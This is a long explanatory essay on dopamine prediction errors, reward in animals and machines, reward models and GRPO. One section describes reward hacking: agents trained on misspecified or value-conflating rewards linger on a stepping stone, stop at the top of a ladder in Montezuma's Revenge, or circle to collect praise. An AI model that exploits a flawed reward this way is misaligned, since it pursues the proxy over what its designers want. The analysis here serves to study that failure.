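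An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the learner expected to take it, regardless of reward. If a mouse turns left after a high tone half the time, turning left produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left 95% of the time, the error falls to 0.05.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal like this in the tail (rear end) of the striatum. Their mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and then went to a port on the left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded side of the brain, and the rise shrank as the mouse learned. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, which made the same movement less predictable. Unexpectedly large or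 small rewards made no significant difference.

The researchers also stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choice, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session, the mice came to choose that side more often. Stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial, and they did not seek out places where they received stimulation. The dopamine therefore seems to have strengthened the link between sound and action without acting as a reward.

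The researchers excluded eight mice because their dopamine signals responded to reward, which earlier work had not found in the tail, and then checked the position of the recording fibre in six of them. The exclusions make the lack of reward responses in the remaining mice less informative, but they do not affect the stimulation results.

A learner with only action prediction errors would never master the task, because it would keep repeating its initial random choices. In Greenstreet's model, a second system uses ordinary reward prediction errors to find the right choices. The action system copies those choices and gradually takes over. The mice behaved as if their brains worked similarly. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

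The same quantity, 1 minus the predicted probability, appears when a neural network learns to imitate recorded actions. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, multiply it by a measure of how well the action turned out. The tail of the striatum seems to skip this multiplication, so the animal in effect learns to imitate its own past actions. Habits formed this way could last long after the rewards that started them have stopped. Greenstreet and colleagues mention associations in the corresponding part of the primate brain that lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

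In 2026, Brown and colleagues reported another signal, which they call a trajectory error. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*, it increases when a mouse moves towards a goal, decreases when the mouse moves away, and grows with speed. An ordinary TD error could behave similarly, since value rises as the mouse nears a goal. Brown and colleagues distinguish the two signals because they follow different spatial patterns across the striatum and occur at different moments. The researchers do not yet know whether the brain uses the trajectory error for learning, steering, or both.

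### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

An ordinary TD learner predicts the average. If one cue always brings 5 drops of juice and another brings 0 or 10 with equal probability, both get a value of 5. *Distributional* reinforcement learning keeps a whole set of predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Each has one learning rate for positive errors, α₊, and another for negative errors, α₋. For the cue with the uncertain outcome, a prediction settles where the two kinds of change balance:

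α₊ × (10 − V) = α₋ × V

V settles at 7.5 if α₊ is three times α₋, at 5 if the two rates are equal, and at 2.5 if α₊ is a third of α₋. For the cue that always brings 5 drops, all three predictions settle at 5. The learner can therefore use the spread of the predictions to judge how uncertain the reward is.

If dopamine neurons work like this, the same reward should excite some and inhibit others. If the uncertain cue now brings 5 drops, the optimistic prediction produces an error of −2.5 and the pessimistic one +2.5.

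In 2020, Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons differed in the size of reward at which their response switched from negative to positive, and in how strongly they responded to positive errors relative to negative ones. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises their evidence. Neurons that favoured positive errors also tended to have higher switching points, and the researchers could decode the distribution of rewards from the whole set of neurons. The link between the two differences is the most convincing part of the evidence, because unrelated quirks of individual neurons would not line up this way.

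*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same link in neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. It also reports that the neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, as the theory predicts.

### Short and long time horizons

Dopamine neurons also differ in their discount factor, γ. With only one discount factor, a cue's value can't always distinguish a small reward soon from a larger one later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, 1 unit of juice after one second and 1.23 units after three seconds both have a value of about 0.90. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.5, the values would be 0.50 and 0.15. The ratio of the two neurons' values depends only on the delay, because the amount of juice cancels out, so a circuit that received both signals could work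 out the delay and the amount separately.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether dopamine neurons discount future rewards at different rates, using four odours that predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. Discount factors varied widely across the 50 neurons analysed, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21.

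Masset and colleagues could use the neurons' responses to an odour to estimate when the water was due. Their method did better than one with a single discount factor at all but the shortest of the four delays. They also analysed 43 of the neurons during a virtual corridor task, and the neurons' discount factors there correlated with those from the odour task (r = 0.45). This suggests that a neuron's time horizon is partly a lasting property of the cell.

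This variety helps to explain dopamine ramps. Of 90 neurons in the corridor, 53 ramped up significantly as the reward approached and 32 ramped down. A neuron's error is positive only if value grows faster than the neuron's discount factor shrinks it. The same rising value can therefore produce an upward ramp in a neuron that discounts future reward only slightly and a downward ramp in one that discounts it steeply.

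A range of discount factors could also explain why people and animals tend to discount rewards steeply over the first part of a delay and less steeply after that, a pattern that no single discount factor γ can reproduce. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already built a model in which many small learners with different discount factors together produce this pattern.

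Reward time horizons may also follow a spatial order. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats these horizons shorten from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) describe dopamine neurons as jointly representing when rewards may come and how large they may be.

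### Swapping one reward for another of equal value

Optimistic and far-sighted neurons still signal errors about how much reward is coming, or when. In 2017, Takahashi and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons also respond when only the kind of reward changes. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), giving rats chocolate or vanilla milk from two wells. The rats liked both flavours equally, and the researchers sometimes swapped the flavours without changing the number of drops. The value error should then be zero, but the neurons fired more at the new flavour, and the extra firing faded over the following trials.

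A learner that predicts features as well as value would produce such an *identity error*. If the rat expects one unit of chocolate and no vanilla, and gets the reverse, the errors are −1 for chocolate and +1 for vanilla. When both flavours are worth the same, these errors cancel in a calculation of value, but they remain if kept as separate numbers. Takahashi and colleagues note that several newer TD models include errors of this kind. *Hot off the press* (2018), a newsletter from NIDA, the US drug-abuse institute where the group works, describes value errors as a special case of a more general error.

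But the extra firing could just mean "something unexpected happened". In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) tested whether it also carries information about what changed, using rats that drank grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. Individual neurons fired about equally for both kinds of swap, but the researchers could tell which flavour had arrived from the pattern across 30 neurons. This worked only in the first trials after a swap, and only for drops whose flavour had changed, so the neurons were not just representing taste. In people, midbrain scans distinguished an unexpected sweet smell from an unexpected savoury one with about 64% accuracy.

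The 30 neurons came from seven rats, and the researchers combined their activity afterwards. No synapse received the combined pattern, so no one has yet shown that the dopamine reaching one part of one brain carries enough detail to identify a flavour.

There is more direct evidence that dopamine matters for this kind of learning. In *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes* (2017), Chang, Gardner and colleagues blocked brief rises in dopamine in rats, which then failed to learn from a change of flavour that left value the same. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) that dopamine release tracked prediction errors about neutral cues before the rats had learned to connect the cues with any reward. However, Collins, Greenfield and colleagues found in *Dynamic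 mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (2016) that accumbens dopamine responded to an unexpected change in a reward's value but not in its identity.

In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) conclude that dopamine carries much more information than value alone. That seems likely, but Schoenbaum also co-wrote the milk, Kool-Aid, blocking and neutral-cue studies, so a clear replication by an unrelated laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

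An identity error can carry information about which reward came, but it does not show whether that reward was a proper one to learn from. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit expects a cigarette and gets nicotine gum. An identity error could register the difference, but it would do the same in a smoker who doesn't want to quit. The error can help sort rewards into those that should be learned from and those that should not, but the standard for sorting them has to come from elsewhere.

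### Dopamine as a learning rate

The standard theory matches dopamine with the prediction error δ in the product α × δ, but some of dopamine's effects look more like changes in the learning rate α. The two are easy to confuse because raising either one speeds up learning from a good surprise. In this example, α is normally 0.2, and an experimenter adds dopamine at the time of the outcome.

| Natural error | Normal change | If dopamine adds 0.5 to the error | If dopamine doubles the learning rate |
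|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The two accounts differ only in the last two rows. Extra error creates learning where there would have been none and can cancel a disappointment, whereas a higher learning rate only magnifies learning that would have happened anyway.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) followed untrained mice as they learned that a cue came before a reward. Differences in the animals' first dopamine responses to reward correlated with how their behaviour developed, but not with the emergence of a signal that might represent the cue's value. Altering dopamine by natural amounts had several effects that did not fit value learning but were predicted by a network that adjusted its policy directly, with dopamine setting the learning rate.

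Grima (2026), in *A global dopaminergic learning rate enables adaptive foraging across many options*, extended the idea to thirsty mice that could choose freely among six sources of water. A model with one changing learning rate for all six sources described how quickly the mice adapted. Accumbens dopamine followed that rate, and altering dopamine changed learning as the model predicted. However, another group has found that accumbens dopamine encodes reward prediction errors regardless of the learning rate, and suspects that the brain sets the rate without dopamine.

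The odour training by Campbell and colleagues is also hard to explain if dopamine only sets the learning rate. Only stimulated dopamine followed the odour, so there was no other reward for a higher learning rate to magnify. On this account, there should not have been even a small response to the odour.

### Dopamine and behaviour in the moment

Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) challenge the error theory more directly in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*. They fixed mice's heads in place and measured with sensors how hard the animals pushed forwards or backwards while a cue predicted a reward. Different groups of dopamine neurons fired during forward and backward pushes, including pushes unrelated to the task. Firing also changed with the size, probability and omission of reward. Researchers usually explain these changes as prediction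 errors, but Bakhurin and colleagues report that force and licking fully account for them. Stimulating or inhibiting the neurons immediately changed the force the mice exerted but had no effect on learning.

This exposes a weakness in conditioning experiments. A mouse that expects more juice also leans forward and licks more, so a neuron that tracks movement can appear to track value. Many older studies recorded licking but not small changes in force. The claim that dopamine has no effect on learning is harder to accept, because Campbell's stimulation gradually changed how cells in the striatum responded to an odour. Campbell and colleagues present their circuit as a counterpoint to this kind of doubt about TD learning. Greenstreet's team found the reverse of Bakhurin's result in the tail of the striatum, where stimulation changed later choices but not current movements.

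Dopamine may well do both. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed data and built a model in which the reward prediction error affects an animal's responses in two ways, by changing what it learns and by acting directly on what it does. A simple version would be

response = a × V + b × δ

where a and b are constants. In the usual TD account of conditioning, b is 0, and a burst of dopamine can alter behaviour only by first altering V. If b is above 0, a mouse may lick harder during a burst even though its prediction of reward has not changed yet.

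### Which departures break the analogy

Some machine learning systems also use more than one error. Distributional learners often perform better than ordinary ones, although they usually average their many predictions before choosing an action. In a simulated maze, Masset's agents made the best choice 94% of the time with two discount factors and 83% of the time with one. Both designs use multiple errors but still learn from one reward, r. The findings on features, optimism and time horizons extend the analogy because they fit the same arrangement, in which V and δ become lists but r remains a single number.

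*Multi-objective* reinforcement learning replaces the single reward r with a list of rewards. A delivery robot might get one reward for speed and another for keeping its distance from people, and learn a separate value for each. Someone still has to decide how to weigh speed against distance, because the errors don't determine that. Identity errors resemble this design, but chocolate and vanilla are features of an outcome, and a learner can predict them without treating either as a separate reward. Separate values for food and drink would be a closer match. Common methods of training language models do the opposite and reduce each answer to a single advantage.

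A dopamine signal that encodes action prediction errors doesn't track reward, but it still has a counterpart in machine learning, because programmers use the same quantity to train systems by imitation. If dopamine sets the learning rate, it corresponds to the term that multiplies the prediction error in the standard update formula, rather than to the error itself.

Direct effects on behaviour are a more serious departure from reinforcement learning. In a standard algorithm, the policy picks the action, and the error comes afterwards and only changes the weights. A developer can therefore stop calculating errors when training ends without changing the machine's behaviour. If Bakhurin or Hennig is right, a mouse that suddenly lost its dopamine bursts would behave differently straight away, before it had learned anything new.

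## What counts as reward in a brain and in a machine

The TD rule takes the reward r as given. Campbell's team could substitute flashes of light for it, but outside the laboratory something in the animal has to turn a drop of juice into a signal it can learn from. A machine's designers also have to write or train a source for r.

### Taste and the slower signal from the gut

Most midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food or drink within a tenth of a second, before the food can have nourished the animal, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, therefore treat the taste of food or water as a cue that predicts relief of a bodily need.

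Their laboratory, led by Zachary Knight at the University of California, San Francisco, has since found a dopamine signal that depends on the nutrients themselves (*Nature*, 2026). *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the pathway as linking a flavour to what happens later in the gut.

In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues gave mice two drinks with different flavours. Licking one sent glucose through a tube into the stomach, and licking the other sent water. The mice could not taste the glucose, yet after six days their preference for the flavour paired with it rose from 35% to 81%. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during training, the mice developed no preference.

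Nutrients infused into the stomach raised dopamine in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what events mean for the animal. The rise began about 48 seconds after the nutrients arrived and lasted nine minutes after the infusion ended. Dopamine in the striatum did not respond. The signal was more than three times as large on the left side of the brain as on the right, and scans of people who had drunk a milkshake pointed to the same small region on the left.

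Release of this dopamine can count as reward for one kind of learning and not for another, whereas r in a standard algorithm can strengthen any action that came before it. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine fibres in this region 20 seconds after mice tasted a calorie-free drink, the mice came to prefer its flavour. But the mice would not work to switch the stimulation on when there was no flavour to learn about. Stimulating the fibres to the nucleus accumbens instead increased eating and drinking already under way, without creating a preference for a flavour. Earlier experiments had found a similar limit with nutrients delivered to the stomach, which animals can learn to obtain by licking a flavoured drink but not by pressing a lever.

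Other gut signals may reinforce behaviour more widely. *Rethinking Appetite* describes experiments from 2018 in which mice learned to stimulate their own gut-to-brain nerve fibres and spent more time where the stimulation happened. Those experiments stimulated the nerve directly, so they may have activated pathways that a meal does not.

Silencing the same dopamine neurons did not stop mice from learning to avoid a flavour they had tasted before an injection that made them ill. Technology Networks' *How Your Brain Learns Aversion After Food Poisoning* describes research in which mice learned to avoid grape Kool-Aid even though the sickness came about 30 minutes after the drink. Christopher Zimmerman, who led the work, found that illness signals reactivate the amygdala's record of the recent flavour. Nutrients, by contrast, have to arrive while the flavour is still present. A programmer would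 normally subtract the sickness from the nourishment and give the learning algorithm a single reward value, r, but the brain seems to learn about the two by different routes, with different limits on timing.

### Reward that depends on the body's needs

A drink that a thirsty monkey will work for may be worth nothing to it an hour later. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build this into the definition of reward. Each thing the body regulates, such as water or temperature, has a set point. *Drive* is the distance between the body's current state and its set points, and reward is the drop in that distance:

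r = distance before − distance after

Suppose the set point for water is 100 units and an animal drinks 5.

| Water before | Water after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward | Reward if distances are squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85 | 20 | 15 | +5 | +175 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +75 |
| 98 | 103 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 100 | 105 | 0 | 5 | −5 | −25 |

The same drink is rewarding to a thirsty animal and unpleasant to a sated one. With plain distances, however, the drink is worth no more at 80 than at 90, which seems wrong because an animal at 80 is much thirstier. A curved measure of distance, such as the square in the last column, fixes this.

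Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable. For example, an animal can't gain extra reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking. If its ideal water level is 100 and reward is the reduction in distance from that level, falling to 90 gives a reward of −10 and returning to 100 gives +10, for a total of zero. If later rewards are discounted, the total is negative, because the loss comes first.

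The formula can't fully explain the fast dopamine burst, since water takes minutes to get from the mouth into the body's tissues. The distance has not changed yet at the first lick, so the brain would have to use taste to estimate the coming change. Dopamine responses to salt do depend on both its taste and the animal's need for sodium, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the theory to explain them.

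An animal's needs also affect the value of cues it learned about in a different state. In experiments Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned to associate one lever with pleasant sugar water and another with extremely salty water. The experimenters then induced a state resembling salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, and the rats went to the salt lever at once. An ordinary TD learner stores one value for each lever, so it would keep avoiding the salt lever until it received the salt again and got a positive reward.

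Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, suggest that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weighs the values by current need:

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Each m is the strength of a need, such as hunger or thirst. Each V has its own TD error, δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(current), which does not depend on the needs. Suppose a spring has a water value of 1 and a food value of 0, and a berry bush has a water value of 0.2 and a food value of 0.8. For a thirsty animal, with weights of 1 for water and 0.2 for food, the spring is worth 1 and the bush 0.36. If the animal becomes hungry instead and the weights swap, the spring is worth 0.2 and the bush 0.84, so the preference reverses without any new learning.

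This is the multi-objective design that identity errors only resembled, except that the body sets the weights instead of a designer. If the brain works this way, some dopamine neurons should signal errors about food and others errors about drink. Millidge and colleagues tested this by reanalysing recordings made while a monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's choices had already shown how much it liked each amount. In 13 neurons, the response depended significantly on the kind of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. When the researchers shuffled the data 1,000 times, they never found that many such neurons. One neuron fired below its normal rate at the picture for the largest amount of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. That would make sense for an error about drink, since banana provides less drink than the average reward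 in the experiment.

However, few neurons were that selective. All of them responded to overall value to some degree, so the monkey's dopamine neurons look more like mixtures than separate food and drink channels.

In rats, too, learned dopamine responses adjust quickly to need. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats until they were full reduced the dopamine response to a food cue without further pairing of cue and food. Reward bases can explain this, but so can a mental map the rat uses to work out what the cue leads to and how much it wants that now.

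### Rewards that depend on a goal

Food and water change the body, but a young male zebra finch gets neither for singing well. It practises its song for weeks, often alone, trying to copy an adult's song from memory.

In 2016, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in adult finches while distorting what the birds heard of their own singing. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the birds heard a frequently distorted syllable without the distortion. This is the pattern of a prediction error, with the quality of the song in place of the reward r.

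Two studies in *Nature* in 2025 extended the finding to young birds learning naturally. Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine rose after attempts closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent ones had been, and fell after attempts further away. Jiaxuan Qi and colleagues also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each attempt. The researchers weren't distorting the sound, so the birds must have supplied the standard themselves.

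What counts as reward also depends on who is present. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a later experiment by Goldberg's group in which male birds could get water while a possible mate responded to their song. Their dopamine neurons stopped responding to the water and to their own singing, and responded instead to the female's call. The water was the same, and a formula based on thirst alone would not predict the difference. A reward-bases model could predict it if the model included a weight for courtship that increased when a female was present.

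People can adopt a goal with no biological meaning and learn from reaching it as if it were a reward. In 2021, Samuel McDougle and colleagues scanned people's brains as they learned which choices led to an abstract picture that the experimenters had told them was the goal. The participants learned from these pictures much as they learned from points, and reaching the goal produced reward-like activity in brain areas rich in dopamine. Areas of the frontal cortex involved in holding a goal in mind seemed to help shape this response. The scanner measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so we can't tell from this study whether dopamine neurons carried the signal.

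### An innate supplier of reward

If memories and instructions can set what counts as reward, it is unclear how much of the brain's reward function is innate. In the essay *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out useless and learns everything within a lifetime. In his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control functions such as hunger and breathing, have largely innate circuits and supply the rewards that train the rest. Byrnes argues that this is less radical than it sounds, because the brain can store roughly 10,000 times as much information as the genome contains.

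The proposal ties the abstract reward r to something physical, and it allows for several training signals at once. Some parts of the learning system would get a general reward, some a reward tailored to their own task, and some a correction for one particular response, such as flinching. This fits the variety among dopamine neurons better than the same signal sent to every part.

Byrnes treats the idea as a working assumption and says he has not looked much into the evidence for or against it. According to a January 2023 note, the essay contains important errors, though Byrnes still accepts much of the broad picture. The songbirds and McDougle's participants do not fit the hypothesis easily, because a learned memory or a spoken instruction determined which outcomes worked as rewards. The hypothesis could explain them if innate circuits reward matching whatever standard the learning system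 currently has. A finch would then inherit the drive to match a song but learn which song to match, and the innate system would have much less control over what the animal pursues.

### Where machines get their reward

The simplest machine reward is a rule that a programmer writes, such as +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 for every move in between. The rule can also imitate how a body regulates itself. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* trains an artificial agent by rewarding it for keeping its internal state within range.

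Nobody can write such a rule for a kind or helpful answer. For this, developers use a reward model, a network that they train on human judgments. People see two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The network gives each answer a score, and the usual method assumes that

probability that people pick A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the choices that people made. The developers then use the network's score as the reward r when they train the language model. The reasons for a score are spread across a large network, so nobody can simply read them off.

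Automatic checks became much more important in 2025. Developers used programs to test a model's code and to compare its mathematics answers with known solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a language model released in January 2025, learned to reason from rewards for passing checks like these and for putting its answers in the right format. In 2025 and 2026, developers commonly used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models for writing and conversation. Some also had one language model grade another's answers against written criteria.

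Taste and reward models both provide a quick evaluation before the outcome is known. In a mouse, signals from the gut arrive within minutes of a meal, and the mouse updates how much it values the flavour. A reward model, by contrast, usually stays fixed while the language model trains on it. If it scores confident answers too highly, the training loop doesn't correct the error until the developers collect new judgments.

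### Rewards chosen for a further end

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave an account of reward that covers both animals and machines. They separate the reward function, which the learner uses, from *fitness*, a measure of how well the learner's whole life goes by some outside standard. For an animal, fitness is roughly the number of surviving descendants. For a machine, it is whatever the designer wants. The best reward function is the one for which

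expected fitness of a learner that spends its life learning from r

is highest. Evolution searches for such functions by selection, and designers do it by trial, error and thought.

Fitness itself would be the best reward for a learner with unlimited time and computing power, but a real animal has to learn what to eat long before it has grandchildren. In one of Singh's simulations, boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The reward functions that led to the most eating also rewarded opening boxes. Opening them was useless at first, but it meant that the agent already knew how when the food appeared. This suggests why play, which does little for survival at the time, might be rewarding in itself.

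A good reward function may therefore reward means as well as ends. This speeds up learning, but r gives the learner no way to distinguish rewards for means from rewards for ends.

### When a reward function treats means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. They start with a true reward r, which expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and its value function V, which is also high for states that merely lead there. A designer's reward function r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from shifting or rescaling, it equals

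r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent can stay on the stepping stone or move on to the goal, but from the goal it always returns to the common state, which is hard to leave. Suppose the goal is worth 20, and an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds on one step in a hundred. With a β of 0.1 and the value of the common state set to 0, the numbers are as follows.

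| State | True reward | Value | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. Its true reward totals 19, or about 0.19 per step, and the designer's reward is about 0.21 per step. Staying on the stepping stone for ever yields 0.96 per step under the designer's reward, so an agent that maximises that reward will stay there, although the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. In this case, any β above about 0.06 is enough to cause this behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very slight conflation has this effect if the goal is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

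A reward model can learn value as if it were reward when the human preferences it is trained on reflect both. Someone comparing two short clips of a game will naturally prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The standard method assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip, so it counts the promising position as reward. Marklund and colleagues show that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and people choose by reward plus expected future reward, the method learns the value function V, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and V.

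Something similar seems to have happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward model based on human judgments. The reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going on. The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. The example also depends on the agent being able to revisit the stepping stone often but not the goal. If the agent can reach the goal quickly and repeatedly, mixing reward and value slightly may do no harm.

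Designers can reward progress more safely. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding a payment of the form

γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

to the reward never changes which policy is best, where Φ is any fixed score for how promising each state is. An agent earns this payment for climbing the ladder and gives it back on the way down, and it gains nothing by waiting at the top. Homeostatic reward has almost the same form, with Φ as minus the distance from the set point, which is why making yourself thirsty doesn't pay.

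If Φ is a fixed value function V, the total becomes r + γV(next) − V(current), which is the TD error. Using this dopamine-like error as the reward would therefore leave the best policy unchanged, whereas using value as the reward could ruin it. The distinction matters for human feedback, which often resembles an error signal, like a burst of dopamine, more than a reward, like a drop of juice. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people training an agent tend to judge how good an action was compared with the best one available. But people don't do this exactly. They praise good steps repeatedly, and an agent that treats the praise as r can collect it by going round in circles.

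### Sweetness as a stand-in for calories

Sweetness is a plausible biological example of rewarding a means to an end. For most of evolutionary history, sweet foods such as ripe fruit and honey reliably contained sugar, so a taste for sweetness led animals to calories. Like the stepping stone, the artificial sweetener sucralose is easy to return to, but it provides none of the calories that made sweetness rewarding.

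In Grove and colleagues' recordings from the mouse amygdala, neurons at first responded very similarly to sucralose and ordinary sugar. Over a single session, the response to licking sucralose weakened while the response to sugar held steady. Unlike Marklund's agent, the brain therefore has a later signal that can lower the value of a misleading cue.

The later signal, which the gut uses to check the earlier one, is also only a proxy for calories. In the gut, the amygdala pathway detects sugar through SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the intestinal wall. Fructose, which provides about as many calories as glucose but does not activate SGLT1, produced no dopamine response in the amygdala. MDG, a modified glucose that activates SGLT1 but that the body can't burn for energy, produced a strong response.

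Whether the mismatch is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it. A drink that tastes of sugar but contains none is a waste of effort if the standard is evolutionary fitness in a world where food was scarce, but it may be the reward that a person trying to lose weight would choose on reflection.

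## What reward changes in the learner, and whether the learner comes to pursue it

Reward has a lasting effect on a learner only when a learning rule uses it to change synapses or network weights. This can happen whether or not the learner has any concept of reward. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a learner shaped by reward will also come to pursue it, and recent experiments on language models have added a good deal of evidence.

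### How dopamine changes a synapse

A burst of dopamine reaches a great many synapses at once, usually after the activity that earned it. Something has to mark the synapses that should change. In the standard account this is an *eligibility trace*, a short-lived chemical mark that forms at a synapse when the cells on both sides of it fire close together. The connection changes only if dopamine arrives before the mark fades:

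change in a connection = α × eligibility trace × dopamine signal

The trace serves the same purpose as x in the example with the tone, the light and the smell, but it remains for a while after the feature has gone.

In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues used slices of mouse brain to measure how long after a connection between nerve cells is active dopamine can still strengthen it. According to the review *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, they released glutamate, the chemical that cortical fibres use, onto a single spine (a tiny bump where a nerve cell receives a connection) and immediately made the receiving cell fire three times. They did this ten times in about a second and then, after a delay that they varied, stimulated dopamine fibres for 0.3 seconds. After 15 rounds they measured the spine, because a larger spine indicates a stronger connection. *Reward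 Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that dopamine enlarged the spine only if it came roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate.

A model in *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection* gives the eligibility trace a time constant of 1 second, so 37% of the trace remains after one second, 14% after two and less than 1% after five. Animals can still learn about rewards that arrive after the trace has faded, because the TD error moves back to earlier cues, and a dopamine burst at each cue can train the synapses that were active just before it.

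Yagishita's result concerns D1 neurons, which form what *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* calls the direct path out of the striatum. D2 neurons form the indirect path. Roughly, the direct path promotes an action and the indirect path suppresses it. In the usual account, a burst of dopamine strengthens eligible connections onto D1 neurons and weakens those onto D2 neurons, while a pause does the reverse. The two changes affect behaviour in the same direction, so a positive error makes the recent action more likely and a negative error makes it less likely.

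*A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* explains that whether a connection strengthens or weakens also depends on whether the incoming signal came before or after the receiving cell fired. Much of the evidence comes from brain slices, and it conflicts. In *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017) therefore recorded from intact rats and found that their connections can change in both directions.

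Since dopamine also varies with movement and other things, a synapse needs some way to respond only to the bursts that should cause learning. Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, propose that a burst causes learning only when it coincides with both a pause in the firing of cells that release acetylcholine and a rise in the receiving cell's voltage. These events all occur at or near the synapse, and the rule doesn't require the synapse or the animal to represent reward.

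### How reward changes a language model

Training a language model with reward is much less local, because a program outside the network calculates how every weight contributed to an answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats the whole answer to a question as a single action with a single reward.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. Suppose it writes eight. Two pass the check and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. The advantage of each answer is

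(reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

which comes to about +1.73 for the two correct answers and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. The numbers change with the success rate.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

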